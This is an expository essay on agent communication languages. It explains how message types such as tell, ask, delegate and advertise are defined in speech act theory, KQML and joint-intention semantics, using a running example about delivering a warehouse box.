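# Message types in agent communication languages: what telling, asking, delegating and advertising commit sender and receiver to

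## Messages as actions, and three meanings of commitment

An agent communication language is a shared format for messages between software agents, which are programs that act with some independence for a person or an organisation. Each message has a type, often called the performative in the technical literature, that labels what the sender is doing, such as telling, asking, handing over a task or offering a service. The content is whatever the type applies to, such as a proposition, a question or an action. Agents written by different programmers can cooperate only if they interpret each type the same way, so designers have tried to define the types exactly. The difficult part is specifying what a message commits its sender and receiver to.

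Suppose agent B runs a delivery van and advertises its services. Agent A asks B whether box 17 is in stock, and B tells A that it is. A then delegates to B the task of delivering box 17 by noon. Here A is the delegator and B is the recipient, and B has not yet replied.

### One message, field by field

B's answer about the box might look like this:

```
type:      tell
sender:    B
receiver:  A
language:  predicate logic
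ontology:  warehouse
content:   in_stock(box17)
```

In the university lecture *Interaction-Centric Coordination*, Nardin (2023) gives the five fields below the type as the minimum. The language field names the notation in which the content is written. The ontology field names an agreed vocabulary, so that A and B mean the same thing by "in_stock". If A sends B the same content with "ask" in the first line, the message is a question from A.

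Natural languages allow the same separation. Payne (2013), in *Ontologies & Communication*, uses the single content "the door is closed" to form a request to close the door, a statement that it is closed and a question about whether it is. The content alone is not a move in a conversation. The philosopher Erik Stenius, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, compares a proposition to a chemical radical, a group of atoms that does not normally exist on its own.

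The separation is useful to designers because a short list of types can serve any subject matter, from motors to parcels, and a receiving program can tell from the first line whether it has a fact to store or a job to consider. It also avoids a problem in human conversation, where the hearer has to work out that "can you pass the salt?" is a request. Singh points out in the book chapter *Communications* that an artificial language can make the type obvious from the syntax, which leaves the more interesting question of what a message causes agents to do. Singh also complains that most designs answered that question only informally, relying on the reader's understanding of a word like "request" while the real meaning lay in whatever procedures handled the messages.

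### Speaking as acting

Agent designers borrowed their message types from the philosophy of language. Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, began with utterances that look like statements but do not report anything. Someone who says "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*" while smashing the bottle is naming the ship, and the sentence is neither true nor false. Such acts can still go wrong. The speaker must have been appointed to name the ship, and a bet generally needs someone to take it.

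Austin went on to argue that all speech is action, and split the action into layers. In the van example, A produces a meaningful string of symbols (the locutionary act), in doing so asks B to deliver the box (the illocutionary act), and by doing so may get B to deliver it (the perlocutionary act). A message type names the illocutionary act. That act succeeds only if the hearer understands the meaning and force of the message, which Austin calls uptake, but the hearer need not comply. In "I ordered him and he obeyed", the obeying is a separate act by the hearer. So A's delegation can be complete and faultless as a message even if B never delivers box 17.

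### Five classes, and where the four types fall

Austin also sorted speech acts into classes, but Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, objected that the result was a list of English verbs with no consistent principle behind it. His replacement, written in 1971 and published in 1975, sorts acts mainly by their point, and then by two features that go with it: the mental state the speaker expresses and the direction of fit between words and world. Searle explains direction of fit with a story from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. At the exit the two lists are identical. If the detective wrote down the wrong item, he can correct his list, but a shopper who came home with pork chops instead of bacon cannot fix the mistake by editing his.

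| Class | Point | Direction of fit | State expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertives | commit the speaker to something's being so | words to world | belief |
| Directives | try to get the hearer to do something | world to words | want |
| Commissives | commit the speaker to a future action | world to words | intention |
| Expressives | express a feeling about something taken as given | none | varies (regret, gratitude) |
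| Declarations | make something so by declaring it | both | none |

(Searle's own name for the first class was "representatives"; "assertives" is now common.)

Tell is an assertive. If the shelf turns out to be empty, B's message was wrong and B can correct it. Ask is a directive, because a question tries to get the hearer to answer, which is itself a speech act.

Delegate also looks like a directive, a category Searle would have liked to merge with commissives because the two share a direction of fit. William Alston and John Kearns had suggested that he do this by showing that a request places the hearer under an obligation. Searle could not make that work, because a request is an attempt to get the hearer to act, and not necessarily to oblige the hearer to. If Alston and Kearns were right, A's message would bind B on arrival. On Searle's view it need not, and B would ordinarily become bound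 through a commissive of its own, such as "I will deliver it".

Rank can determine whether a message is an order or a request. When a general asks a private to clean the room, it is probably an order, but when a private asks a general, it is at most a request. Singh leaves rank out of the meaning of the message types. Commands and requests call for the same thing, and a separate rule states who may command whom. This keeps the definitions simple, but anyone who wants to know whether the receiver was free to refuse has to check the separate rule.

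Advertise has no class of its own. Searle treats the related verb "announce" as a manner of speaking rather than a type of act, since every announcement must also be a statement, an order, a promise or the like. By the same reasoning, B's advertisement must also be another kind of act. It could be an assertive (B is able to deliver boxes), a commissive (B will deliver if somebody asks) or a directive (an invitation to send work). Suppose A's job arrives when the van is full. B would break a promise by refusing the job if the advertisement was a conditional promise, but not if it only stated an ability.

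### Believing and intending, in symbols

Most formal definitions of message types use operators for mental states. Bel(A, p) reads "A believes that p", and Int(B, p) reads "B intends to bring it about that p". An intention here is a goal that the agent has settled on, which is more than a wish. Because an operator applied to a sentence yields another sentence, operators can stack:

Bel(A, Int(B, delivered(box17)))

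Read from the outside in, this formula means that A believes B intends to deliver box 17. This is a fact about A, and it can be true even if B has no such intention. B can also have the intention without A knowing. The order of Bel and Int matters too. Int(B, Bel(A, delivered(box17))) means that B intends A to believe the box has been delivered, which either an honest courier or a fraud might intend.

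Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, use cases to work out how many levels of nested belief an agent needs. To recognize a disagreement, an agent needs two levels, its own belief and its belief about the other agent's belief. A successful lie takes three. If B lies to A that box 17 is on the shelf, B believes that the shelf is empty, and also believes that A believes that B believes the box is there. A needs a fourth level to suspect the lie. There seems to be no natural limit to the number of levels.

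In the usual formal reading of belief, an agent believes p when p holds in every possible world compatible with its beliefs. This gives a clean logic, but the agent is unrealistic because it draws every consequence of its beliefs and never contradicts itself. Cohen and Perrault accept this idealisation and admit that it is too strong for people. For their second operator, WANT, they set aside the differences between wishing, desiring and intending, and they concede that they have no satisfactory formal meaning for the operator.

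### A request as a step in a plan

With those two operators Cohen and Perrault could treat a speech act exactly as planning programs treated a physical action. A planner knows each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action, and its effects, which hold afterwards. Given a goal, it looks for an action with that effect, then for actions that would bring about the preconditions, and so on back to the present situation. Their final definition of a request is short:

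```
REQUEST(speaker, hearer, act)
  can-do precondition:  hearer can do act
  want precondition:    speaker believes speaker wants
                        to make this request
  effect:               hearer believes speaker believes
                        speaker wants act
```

Suppose A wants box 17 delivered by noon and picks B to deliver it. The preconditions for the delivery are that B is able to make it and wants to. If A thinks B already wants to, the plan is finished and A sends nothing. Otherwise A needs an action that makes B want to deliver the box, such as Cohen and Perrault's CAUSE-TO-WANT. This action requires B to believe that A wants the delivery and that B is able to make it. A request achieves the first requirement, so A sends one.

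The request's only effect is that B knows what A wants. A separate step, CAUSE-TO-WANT, takes B from knowing this to wanting to deliver, and Cohen and Perrault acknowledge that their version of it trivialises the process. In their system, an agent that knows what you want and thinks it can do it comes to want it too. Real recipients have other jobs, prices and reasons to refuse. The separation between the two steps still holds despite this simplification. A can make its wish known, but B decides on adoption, which means taking over the task as its own. Payne makes the general point that a speaker cannot usually force a hearer into a desired mental state.

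Telling has the same structure. INFORM makes the hearer believe that the speaker believes the content, and a separate step, CONVINCE, makes the hearer believe the content itself. A question is then a request to inform. But A cannot ask B to inform it that box 17 is in stock, because A does not know whether it is. So Cohen and Perrault add an act of informing *whether*. Its precondition is that B believes the box is in stock or B believes it is not, and A can think that this holds without knowing which B believes.

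Cohen and Perrault had to revise their definition of the request operator. At first, its precondition was that A must believe that B can deliver and that B believes so too. That fails for requests through a third party, such as "Ask Tom to tell me where the key is". The planner had to know in advance that the go-between believed Tom knew where the key was, which is unnecessary. Cohen and Perrault therefore removed the speaker's beliefs from the precondition and added that anyone who receives a request may conclude that its sender thought the preconditions held. If A asks a dispatcher to ask B for the delivery, the dispatcher may thus conclude that A believes B can manage it. However, a go-between who relays a request without believing that the hearer can carry it out is open to a charge of insincerity.

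None of this settles when a recipient has done what the sender asked. Singh proposes a test for directives that is stricter than the bare outcome. The content must come true, and at every moment until then the hearer must both intend it and know how to achieve it:

(Int(B, p) and B knows how to achieve p) *until* p

If B forgets the job at ten and a neighbour happens to carry the box over at eleven, the customer has the box, but A's directive fails Singh's test. If B is still working on the delivery when the neighbour brings the box, the directive passes, because Singh does not require the hearer's own actions to produce the result. Requiring that would raise the difficult question of when an agent has really done something. The test for a promise is the same, with the speaker in the hearer's place. Singh expects promises to be easier to enforce in artificial systems because they involve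 only one agent's actions and intentions.

### Three things that "commit" can mean

Cohen and Perrault deliberately left obligations out of their model and said that modeling promises would require a better understanding of them. The extent of this omission is easy to miss because "commitment", in writing about agents, can mean a private intention, something one agent owes another, or a duty under a rule. An agent can have any one of these without the other two.

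Suppose B reads A's message and decides to deliver the box, but sends no reply. B now has an intention, which only B can inspect and which B can later drop without telling anyone. If B drops it, A may be disappointed, but B will not have broken a promise.

Now suppose that B answers "I will deliver it by noon" and has no plan to do so. B still has a social commitment: B, the debtor, owes the delivery to A, the creditor, and anyone who saw the message can check that B owes it. Austin holds that the missing intention makes no difference. He quotes Hippolytus, in the play by Euripides, who says that his tongue swore but his heart did not. If promising were an inward act that the words only reported, every cheat would have that excuse. Austin replies that "our word is our bond", so a promise made in bad faith is deceitful but still a promise. He also treats the speaker's commitment as a conventional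 effect, part of the act of promising itself, unlike the changes in belief or feeling that the words may cause in a hearer. Ending the commitment is also a public matter, whereas a speaker can drop an intention without anyone's permission. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker takes back Monday's promise on Wednesday because the person who received it allows this.

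The third case needs no promise from B. Suppose the depot has a rule that any van on duty must take whatever jobs A hands out before ten o'clock. A's message at half past nine then puts B under an obligation, even if B refuses at once and means it. The obligation comes from the norm and the position it gives A. Searle's armed robber has no such norm behind his order, and can order people to raise their hands only because he has a gun.

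A definition of "delegate" therefore has to specify which of these, if any, the message creates, and whether B must do something first. The older approach, mental-state semantics, defines messages in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. The two best-known agent languages, KQML (the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and the standard of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), both use it. Under this approach, an outsider who wants to know whether B is bound to deliver box 17 has to find out what B intends. The rival approach, commitment semantics, defines a message by the publicly recorded commitments that it creates or changes, so the outsider can find the answer by reading the messages.

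## KQML: telling, asking and advertising between knowledge bases

KQML came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a research programme that the US defence agency DARPA started around 1990. Its members wanted expert systems, databases and planning programs written by different teams to use one another's knowledge while running. One group designed the Knowledge Interchange Format, a common notation for content. Another worked on shared ontologies, since two programs can use the same word differently. *KQML as an agent communication language* (Finin, Labrou and Mayfield, 1995) gives the example of a physicist and a car enthusiast who both talk about velocity. The External Interfaces Working Group worked on the messages themselves, and KQML was its main result.

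*KQML* (Shapiro and Chalupsky, 1992) describes work on an early version of the language, in which one program asks and the other answers. The requester controls the whole exchange, and the provider cannot make requests of its own. Messages pass between them through facilitators, which Shapiro and Chalupsky compare to secretaries. In their example, a client asks whether the Ackermann function is primitive recursive. Its facilitator looks for an expert, finds one whose own facilitator can translate the question into German, and brings back the answer, which is no. Neither facilitator has any knowledge of recursive function theory. The job requires only knowledge of how to find an expert and how questions and answers work.

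In *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language*, Finin, Weber and colleagues (1993) asked programmers to treat every agent as if it managed a knowledge base, whatever its internal code. A sender uses tell to report that a sentence is in its own knowledge base, and ask-if to ask whether a sentence is in the receiver's. They reserved about forty type names. An agent was free to support only a few of them and to add its own types, but a program that used a reserved name differently did not comply. They defined each type by what it implies about the sender, reasoning that autonomous agents may have conflicting agendas, so the receiver must stay free to choose its own course of action.

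These definitions were written in English prose, and their meanings changed over time. In 1993, deny took a whole message as its content and negated it, so denying a tell meant "this sentence is not in my knowledge base". *A semantics approach for KQML* (Labrou and Finin, 1994) gave the first formal semantics, in which deny took an ordinary sentence and meant that the sender did not believe it. *A Proposal for a new KQML Specification* (Labrou and Finin, 1997) revised the whole list, and deny then meant that the sender believed the opposite. An agent with no record of box 17 could truthfully deny a sentence about it in the 1994 sense but not in the 1997 sense. As late as 1996, *Evaluation of KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Mayfield, Labrou and Finin) called the semantics "still an open issue".

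### How the definitions work

*Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, a 1997 conference paper by Labrou and Finin, gives the fullest published account of what KQML messages commit sender and receiver to. It formally defines five message types. Each definition has preconditions for the sender and the receiver, which must hold for the sender to send the message properly and for the receiver to accept and process it. The postconditions describe both agents after the receiver has processed the message but before it answers. The completion condition describes the state in which the message has served its purpose, which may take several more messages to reach.

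The conditions use Bel and Int, as before, together with Want, Know and Proc. Here Bel(A, p) means that p is true for A, or that A can prove p. For a program written in the logic language Prolog, a belief is whatever the program can derive. Know applies only to the states and actions of agents, not to bare facts, so Know(A, Bel(B, in_stock(box17))) is well formed and Know(A, in_stock(box17)) is not. Proc(B, m) means that B passes message m to the code that handles messages of its type. Below, S is the sender and R is the receiver.

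### Advertising

```
advertise(S, R, m)        m is a message from R to S
  Pre(S):      Int(S, Proc(S, m))
  Pre(R):      none
  Post(S):     Know(S, Know(R, Int(S, Proc(S, m))))
  Post(R):     Know(R, Int(S, Proc(S, m)))
  Completion:  Know(R, Int(S, Proc(S, m)))
```

An agent that sends an advertisement must intend to process the kind of message it advertises, and afterwards the receiver knows of that intention. If B advertises to A that it takes questions about stock, the advertisement is complete as soon as A knows that B intends to process them. The receiver need not be in any particular state beforehand, so an advertisement can open a conversation. Agent Cards serve a similar purpose in today's Agent2Agent protocol.

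KQML's designers have described an advertisement as a report of ability, an invitation and a promise. In the 1993 draft, Finin and colleagues took it to mean that the sender is "particularly suited" to process certain messages. Mayfield and colleagues describe a stock server's advertisement as an announcement of what the server is and an invitation to send it requests. Labrou and Finin call advertise a commissive act because it commits the sender to process the advertised message.

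But a commitment to process a message is weak. In the formal semantics, Proc guarantees only that the message reaches the code that handles it, not that the code handles it properly. If A's job arrives when the van is full, and B's code reads the job and turns it down, B has kept to its advertisement. Labrou and Finin describe a stronger commitment in the prose of the specification. They write that agents are "committed to accepting and properly processing" what they advertise, and in one example an agent answers a question "as committed to do". A programmer who had read only the specification would expect an answer from B.

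The commitment is also weak. The formula contains only B's intention, with no term for an obligation to A. B can also end the commitment without A's agreement. An unadvertise message cancels one advertisement, and an unregister message to B's facilitator cancels all the advertisements B has placed there.

### Asking

```
ask-if(S, R, p)           m is this ask-if message
  Pre(S):      Want(S, Know(S, Y)) and Know(S, Int(R, Proc(R, m)))
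  Pre(R):      Int(R, Proc(R, m))
  Post(S):     Int(S, Know(S, Y))
  Post(R):     Know(R, Want(S, Know(S, Y)))
  Completion:  Know(S, Y')
               Y and Y' are each Bel(R, p) or not Bel(R, p)
```

The sender wants to know whether the receiver believes p, and already knows that the receiver intends to process the question. After processing the message, the receiver knows what the sender wants to find out. The question is complete when the sender knows whether the receiver believes p. A therefore learns what B believes about box 17, and B's answer can correctly report that belief even if the shelf is empty.

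The second part of the sender's precondition is the same as the completion condition of an advertisement sent by R to S. So A may not ask about box 17 until it knows, normally from an advertisement, that B takes such questions. Labrou and Finin added this rule. In 1994, they had put no precondition on the receiver of a question, because they assumed for simplicity that agents know what other agents know, but they already thought that only an advertisement should eventually be able to start a conversation. For users who find the rule too strict, they suggest a separate type, proactive-ask-if, which requires only that the sender want to know.

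### Telling

```
tell(S, R, p)
  Pre(S):      Bel(S, p) and Know(S, Want(R, Know(R, Y)))
  Pre(R):      Int(R, Know(R, Y))
  Post(S):     Know(S, Know(R, Bel(S, p)))
  Post(R):     Know(R, Bel(S, p))
  Completion:  Know(R, Bel(S, p))
               Y is Bel(S, p) or not Bel(S, p)
```

(In print, Y is a belief of the receiver's, which would mean that A wants to find out what A itself believes. The letters were probably left over from ask-if, where R is the agent that answers.)

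To tell A that box 17 is in stock, B must believe that it is and must know that A wants B's view, which A's question established. The tell is complete when A knows that B believes the box is there, even if A disagrees because it saw a courier carry the box away this morning. Cohen and Perrault drew the same distinction between informing and convincing, but KQML has no act of convincing. It does have insert, which asks the receiver to add a sentence to its own knowledge base. Labrou and Finin allow an agent to send an insert only if the receiver has advertised that it accepts such requests.

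Under the precondition about A's wishes, B cannot properly tell A that the warehouse is on fire if A has never asked. Labrou and Finin acknowledge that their tell excludes unsolicited information, and they offer proactive-tell, which keeps only the precondition Bel(S, p). They let KQML's users decide which definition goes with which name.

Another precondition is that B believes what it tells A. In 1994 Labrou and Finin assumed that all agents are sincere to the best of their ability. If B lies, it misuses the message type, but A cannot tell this from the message and has no claim against B under the definition.

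In 1993 Finin and colleagues provided a field called "force" for how firmly a tell bound its sender. A sender that set it to "permanent" guaranteed that it would never deny the meaning of the message, so other agents could skip checking whether an old fact still held. The default was "tentative". Labrou and Finin's 1997 list of reserved fields has no such option. Under their specification, B can tell A at 10:00 that box 17 is in stock and, if A asks again at 10:05, reply with an untell, which means that the sentence is not in B's knowledge base.

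### Sorry

```
sorry(S, R, m)            m is an earlier message from R to S
  Pre(S):      Proc(S, m)
  Pre(R):      SendMsg(R, S, m)
  Post(S):     Know(S, Know(R, Proc(S, m))) and not Post_m(S)
  Post(R):     Know(R, Proc(S, m)) and not Post_m(R)
  Completion:  Know(R, Proc(S, m))
```

SendMsg(R, S, m) means that R sent m to S, and Post_m stands for the postconditions that m would otherwise have had. The sender of a sorry has processed m and has no response, or no further response, to give. The receiver learns this, and nobody should infer the usual results of m from m itself. If an earlier message had already established one of those results, that result still holds.

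Labrou and Finin allow an agent to reply sorry when it could not produce a response and also when it "did not want to". A sorry can follow almost any message except another sorry or an error, which is the reply to a message that the receiver cannot understand. Its precondition, Proc(S, m), is that agent S processes message m, which is also what an agent commits itself to when it advertises. An agent that replies sorry to a message it advertised has therefore kept its commitment, even though it declined to answer.

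### Box 17 in KQML, and a grammar for conversations

In the specification's syntax, B's advertisement contains a template of the question it is willing to process, with a variable where the box number will go:

```
(advertise
  :sender B  :receiver A  :reply-with ad1
  :language KQML  :ontology kqml-ontology
  :content (ask-if
             :sender A  :receiver B  :in-reply-to ad1
             :language Prolog  :ontology warehouse
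             :content "in_stock(Box)"))
```

A fills in the template and B answers:

```
(ask-if
  :sender A  :receiver B  :in-reply-to ad1  :reply-with q1
  :language Prolog  :ontology warehouse
  :content "in_stock(box17)")

(tell
  :sender B  :receiver A  :in-reply-to q1  :reply-with t1
  :language Prolog  :ontology warehouse
  :content "in_stock(box17)")
```

The labels link the messages. A's question cites ad1 to show that it is responding to the advertisement, and B's tell cites q1. If B's records had no entry for the box, B would reply with an untell. If they showed that the box was gone, B could reply with a deny.

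Labrou and Finin also wrote a grammar of permitted conversations, in which whole messages take the place of words. Without the fields, and leaving brokers aside, the rules for these types come to this:

```
conversation  →  advertise followup
followup      →  nothing  |  sorry  |  question
question      →  ask-if   |  ask-if reply
reply         →  tell     |  sorry
```

Replacing one symbol at a time produces the exchange about box 17:

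```
conversation
  ⇒  advertise followup
  ⇒  advertise question
  ⇒  advertise ask-if reply
  ⇒  advertise ask-if tell
```

The full grammar is a working Prolog program that also checks the fields. A tell must come from the agent that received the question, cite the right label and repeat the content. Labrou and Finin used heuristics to match the rules to the definitions, rather than deducing the rules from them. For instance, one message type may precede another if it helps to establish the other's preconditions, so an ask-if can come before a tell, but a tell cannot come first.

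A component that runs this grammar could monitor an agent's traffic and stop it from sending a message out of turn. It could not flag B's failure to answer, because the grammar accepts "advertise, ask-if" as a conversation, just as it accepts the longer version. Labrou and Finin do not define a complete conversation, so the grammar cannot distinguish an unanswered question from an abandoned one.

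### Achieve

None of these types hands over work. For that KQML has achieve, which Labrou and Finin explain in the specification: the receiver "is asked to want to try" to make the content true. A's job for B would look like this, with ad2 as the label of an earlier advertisement in which B offered to process such messages:

```
(achieve
  :sender A  :receiver B  :in-reply-to ad2  :reply-with job1
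  :language Prolog  :ontology warehouse
  :content "delivered_by(box17, noon)")
```

The phrase "want to try" goes back to the 1993 draft, in which Finin and colleagues wrote that, technically, the sender A wants the recipient B to want to make the sentence p true, or Want(A, Want(B, p)). Adopting the task is a separate step for B, as in Cohen and Perrault's planner.

B could satisfy an achieve without delivering the box, by writing "delivered_by(box17, noon)" into its knowledge base, which would make the sentence true for B. Labrou and Finin recognize this and say that the type makes sense only when the knowledge base represents the real world and the sentence becomes true through some action in that world. In their example, A sends an achieve to set the torque of motor 1 to 5. B sets it and may, but need not, send a tell that the torque is now 5. Later A sends an unachieve, and B restores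 the previous setting, which A never knew.

Once the achieve for box 17 arrives, B's advertisement commits it only to processing the message. B can then deliver the box, with or without reporting it, send a sorry, or do nothing and stay silent. Because the reserved list contains no message type for accepting a job, A cannot tell until noon whether a silent B is delivering the box or doing nothing. People usually make a request first and get a promise in reply. In KQML, the recipient's only commissive act comes before the request, when B does not yet know which box A has in mind or whether the van will be full, so it is not surprising that B commits itself to so little.

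The meaning of unachieve, the message for withdrawing a job, changed between 1993 and 1997. In 1993 it was the denial of an achieve, so it meant that A no longer wanted the delivery. In 1997 it became a request to reverse what B had done. If A changes its mind while the box is still on the van, the older meaning fits, but under the newer one A would be asking B to undo a delivery that B has not made.

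### Brokers

An agent that advertises to an ordinary agent commits itself to that agent alone. An advertisement to a facilitator counts as one to the whole community, and the facilitator may replace its own name in it with the name of any agent registered with it. The advertiser therefore commits itself to process messages from agents it does not know.

A can now send F a broker-one message with its question inside:

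```
broker-one(S, F, ask-if(S, _, p))
               D is an agent able to process m
               m is ask-if(F, D, p)
  Pre(S):      Want(S, SendMsg(F, D, m))
  Pre(F):      F is a facilitator
  Post(S):     Know(S, SendMsg(F, D, m))
  Post(F):     SendMsg(F, D, m)
  Completion:  F forwards to S the message tell(_, S, p)
```

The underscore marks a missing name. A wants F to send the question to a suitable agent. F searches its advertisements, picks B and sends B the question under F's own name. B tells F that the box is in stock. F removes B's name, wraps the tell in a forward message and sends it to A, which completes the broker-one.

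Labrou and Finin work out what this means for each pair of agents. F and B have an ordinary question and answer, so F knows that B believes the box is in stock. The exchange between A and F is different because F only passed on another agent's words. A may not conclude that F believes anything about the box, but does learn that some agent believes it is in stock. B is unaware that A has learned this, and the definition places no conditions on B with respect to A. If the shelf turns out to be empty, the false assertion was the one B made to F. F never asserted that the box was there, and A cannot complain to B because it does not know B's name.

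The specification also has two types that leave A better informed:

| Type sent to the facilitator | Who puts the question to B | Where B's answer goes | Does A learn who answered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| broker-one | the facilitator, under its own name | to the facilitator, which forwards it | no |
| recruit-one | the facilitator, passing on A's question as A's | to A | yes |
| recommend-one | A, after receiving B's advertisement | to A | yes |

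All three can carry an achieve message as well as a question. If A uses broker-one to delegate the delivery, B receives the job as if it came from F, and A does not find out whose van has the box.

### Two types or forty

In 1995 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque argued that KQML's long list of message types contained essentially two kinds of act, requests and assertions, with many kinds of content. Smith and Cohen repeat the argument in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* and add that KQML lacked a precise semantics. Without one, two designers could not be sure that they meant the same thing by a type, and anyone who added a type had no standard to follow. The changes to deny suggest that this criticism was fair. Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999) report in *Agent Communication Languages* that Cohen also disliked the word "performative". In philosophy it describes utterances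 such as "I hereby request", which succeed because the speaker says them, and Cohen held that some KQML types do not work that way.

Most of the messages on the list fit Cohen and Levesque's two kinds. Ask-if, insert, achieve and broker-one are requests, and tell, untell, deny and sorry are assertions. Advertise would be a third kind if it were a commissive, but its formal effect is like that of tell. The receiver knows something about the sender's state, though that state is an intention instead of a belief. Labrou and Finin state in a comment that advertise commits its sender, but their formulas would be the same if it merely reported the sender's plans, so the criticism still applies to their semantics on this point.

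There is still a practical case for a longer list of message types. Mayfield and colleagues point out that with only a few types, designers have to put the distinctions into the content, which KQML software does not read. A facilitator, for example, has to recognise an advertisement without interpreting its content. Mayfield and colleagues also admit that the types in a long list can overlap.

The 1997 definitions are more precise. A programmer can see from them that a tell needs a prior question and that a sorry cancels the usual results. But Labrou and Finin give no formal model of wanting or intending, and no axioms for belief. They left these out deliberately, because any such model would tie KQML to one theory of how agents work, and because they thought the heavy logic would put off the developers they were writing for. As a result, a receiver can infer very little from a message. If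 B tells A that box 17 is in stock, and then that the van is late if box 17 is in stock, A cannot infer from KQML's semantics that B believes the van is late. A would need a separate theory of B's reasoning, which Labrou and Finin suggest supplying through the ontology field.

Two years later Labrou and colleagues conceded that nobody had worked out how to check whether an agent conforms to definitions of this kind. They expected programmers whose agents had no explicit beliefs or intentions to rely on their own understanding of words like "tell". Different KQML systems generally could not exchange messages, which they attributed mainly to the lack of any real incentive to make this possible. They thought the lack of standard services for naming and registering agents was a more pressing problem than the semantics. The names of the message types have nevertheless lasted, and Jason, a platform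 for programming agents, implements a set of them.

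## Requests that form teams: the joint-intention account

A KQML user who sends B an achieve message for box 17 has to wait until noon to find out whether B took the job. KQML also lacks a model of intention. Cohen and Levesque already had one, and in 1996 Smith and Cohen used it to build a semantics for messages. They treat a request as an attempt to form a team, and an acceptance as the reply that completes the team.

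### Goals that persist

In 1990 Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, analysed intention by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal:

```
PGoal(B, p, q)
  B believes that p is false
  B has the goal that p eventually becomes true
  B keeps this goal until B believes
     that p is true, or
     that p will never be true, or
     that q is false
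```

Here q is B's reason for having the goal. Suppose B wants to deliver box 17 by noon because A wants it delivered. B may stop trying only once it believes that the box has arrived, that it cannot arrive by noon, or that A no longer wants it delivered, so B may not drop the goal just to take a better-paid job. An intention is a persistent goal to have done an action while believing throughout that one was doing it. If box 17 got into the van by mistake and B drops it off without noticing, the customer has the box, but B has not carried out an intention to deliver it.

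### Why a team needs more than shared intentions

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) extended the theory to joint action. In its example, two people drive in convoy, and one leads until the other knows the way home. Suppose each intends to do his part, and both know this. If the leader realises that he does not know the way, he has to give up the goal, and he can speed off without telling the follower. A misunderstanding can also break up the convoy. If the follower pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way, and drive on.

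The obvious remedy is to make both drivers keep the goal until they mutually believe that it is achieved or impossible. (They mutually believe something if both believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on without end.) But an agent that privately discovers that a goal is impossible cannot go on pursuing it. Levesque and colleagues therefore allow the agent to drop the goal, provided that it takes on another one, which is to make its discovery mutually believed. Smith and Cohen use a version of this called a persistent weak achievement goal, or PWAG:

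```
PWAG(B, A, p, q) holds in any of these cases:
  B does not believe p         and has a persistent goal that p
  B believes p                 and has a persistent goal to make
                               this mutually believed with A
  B believes p is impossible   and has the same kind of goal
  B believes q is false        and has the same kind of goal
```

The goal is "weak" because A can count on B only to be either working on the delivery or trying to tell A why it isn't. A and B have a joint persistent goal when they mutually believe that p is not yet true and that both want it to be, and when each keeps a weak goal towards the other until they mutually believe that p is true, impossible or irrelevant.

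### Messages as attempts

Smith and Cohen define every message as an attempt in which the sender hopes to achieve a goal and intends to achieve at least a minimum result. If the message fails to achieve that minimum, the sender will try again. If B refuses to deliver the box, A need not ask again, but if B did not hear the request, A will repeat it.

The definitions are easier to read with a few abbreviations:

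```
d    B delivers box 17 by noon
r    A's reason: the customer needs the box by noon
WA = PWAG(A, B, d, r)      A's weak goal that B deliver
WB = PWAG(B, A, d, WA)     B's weak goal to deliver,
                           with WA as its reason
```

| Message | Definition |
|---|---|
| request (A) | hoped for: d and WB; minimum: B believes that they mutually believe that A has a PWAG for both |
| inform (either) | hoped for: the hearer believes that the content is mutually believed; minimum: the hearer believes they mutually believe that the speaker believes it |
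| accept (B) | B informs A that WB holds |
| refuse (B) | B informs A that WB does not hold and never will |
| withdraw (A) | A informs B that WA no longer holds |
| renege (B) | B informs A that it will never again have the goal of delivering |

The definition of inform comes from a later paper, *Designing conversation policies using joint intention theory* (Smith, Cohen and colleagues, 1998). The 1996 paper uses "assert" instead, with which the speaker aims only to get the hearer to believe that the speaker believes the content. Neither requires the hearer to have asked first, so B can report a warehouse fire unprompted, which KQML's tell does not allow.

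In a request of this kind, A wants B to deliver box 17 because A wishes it, so an accidental delivery would not fully satisfy A. The request also binds A before B has answered. Smith and Cohen assume that agents are sincere, meaning that an agent never wants another to believe something false. A request is an attempt to make B believe that A has a weak goal, so a sincere A must have that goal. From then on, if the customer cancels, A has to let B know.

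B has no such duty yet and may refuse for any reason. A refusal frees A from its commitments towards B, though A may still want the box delivered and look for another van. The "never" in the definition seems too strong. If B refuses at nine because the van is full, then accepts the same job at ten because another customer has cancelled, what B told A at nine was false under that definition.

Smith and Cohen justify binding the sender, A, first by arguing that A can expect the receiver, B, to accept or refuse. But none of their definitions obliges B to reply, so if B stays silent, A remains committed to a team that may never form.

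### From request and acceptance to a joint goal

Suppose A makes its request at 9:30 and B accepts two minutes later. Smith and Cohen's main theorem is that the two messages together create a joint persistent goal, for which they sketch a proof. In the van example, it goes like this:

1. A is sincere, so its request shows that it has WA.
2. B is sincere, so its acceptance shows that it has WB, the goal of delivering because A wants it.
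3. Both messages arrive, and both agents know that messages arrive and that the other is sincere. They therefore mutually believe that WA and WB hold.
4. They also mutually believe that the box has not arrived and that both want B to deliver it. Each will keep its weak goal until they mutually believe that the delivery is done, impossible or no longer wanted.

These are the conditions for a joint persistent goal that B deliver the box, with WA as the reason. B's commitment depends on A still wanting the delivery, and A's depends on the customer needing it.

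At 11:15 the van breaks down, and B concludes that the delivery cannot reach the customer by noon. B drops the goal of delivering, and strictly speaking the joint persistent goal ends then, before A knows about the failure. But B's weak goal survives in its third form, so B has a persistent goal to make the failure mutually believed. B sends A a message and tries again if nothing suggests that A has received it. Once A acknowledges the message, both are free of the commitment, and A can look for another van.

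In the meantime, A may not give up on B merely because it suspects trouble. Levesque and colleagues argue that this is rational because A can rely on B to say if A is wasting its time, and because a team would collapse if its members quit at the first doubt.

B has no duty to notify A until it believes the delivery is impossible. If B thinks a mechanic has one chance in ten of getting the van going, it can wait without telling A, although A would probably want to know at once. A designer who wants early warnings has to add them separately.

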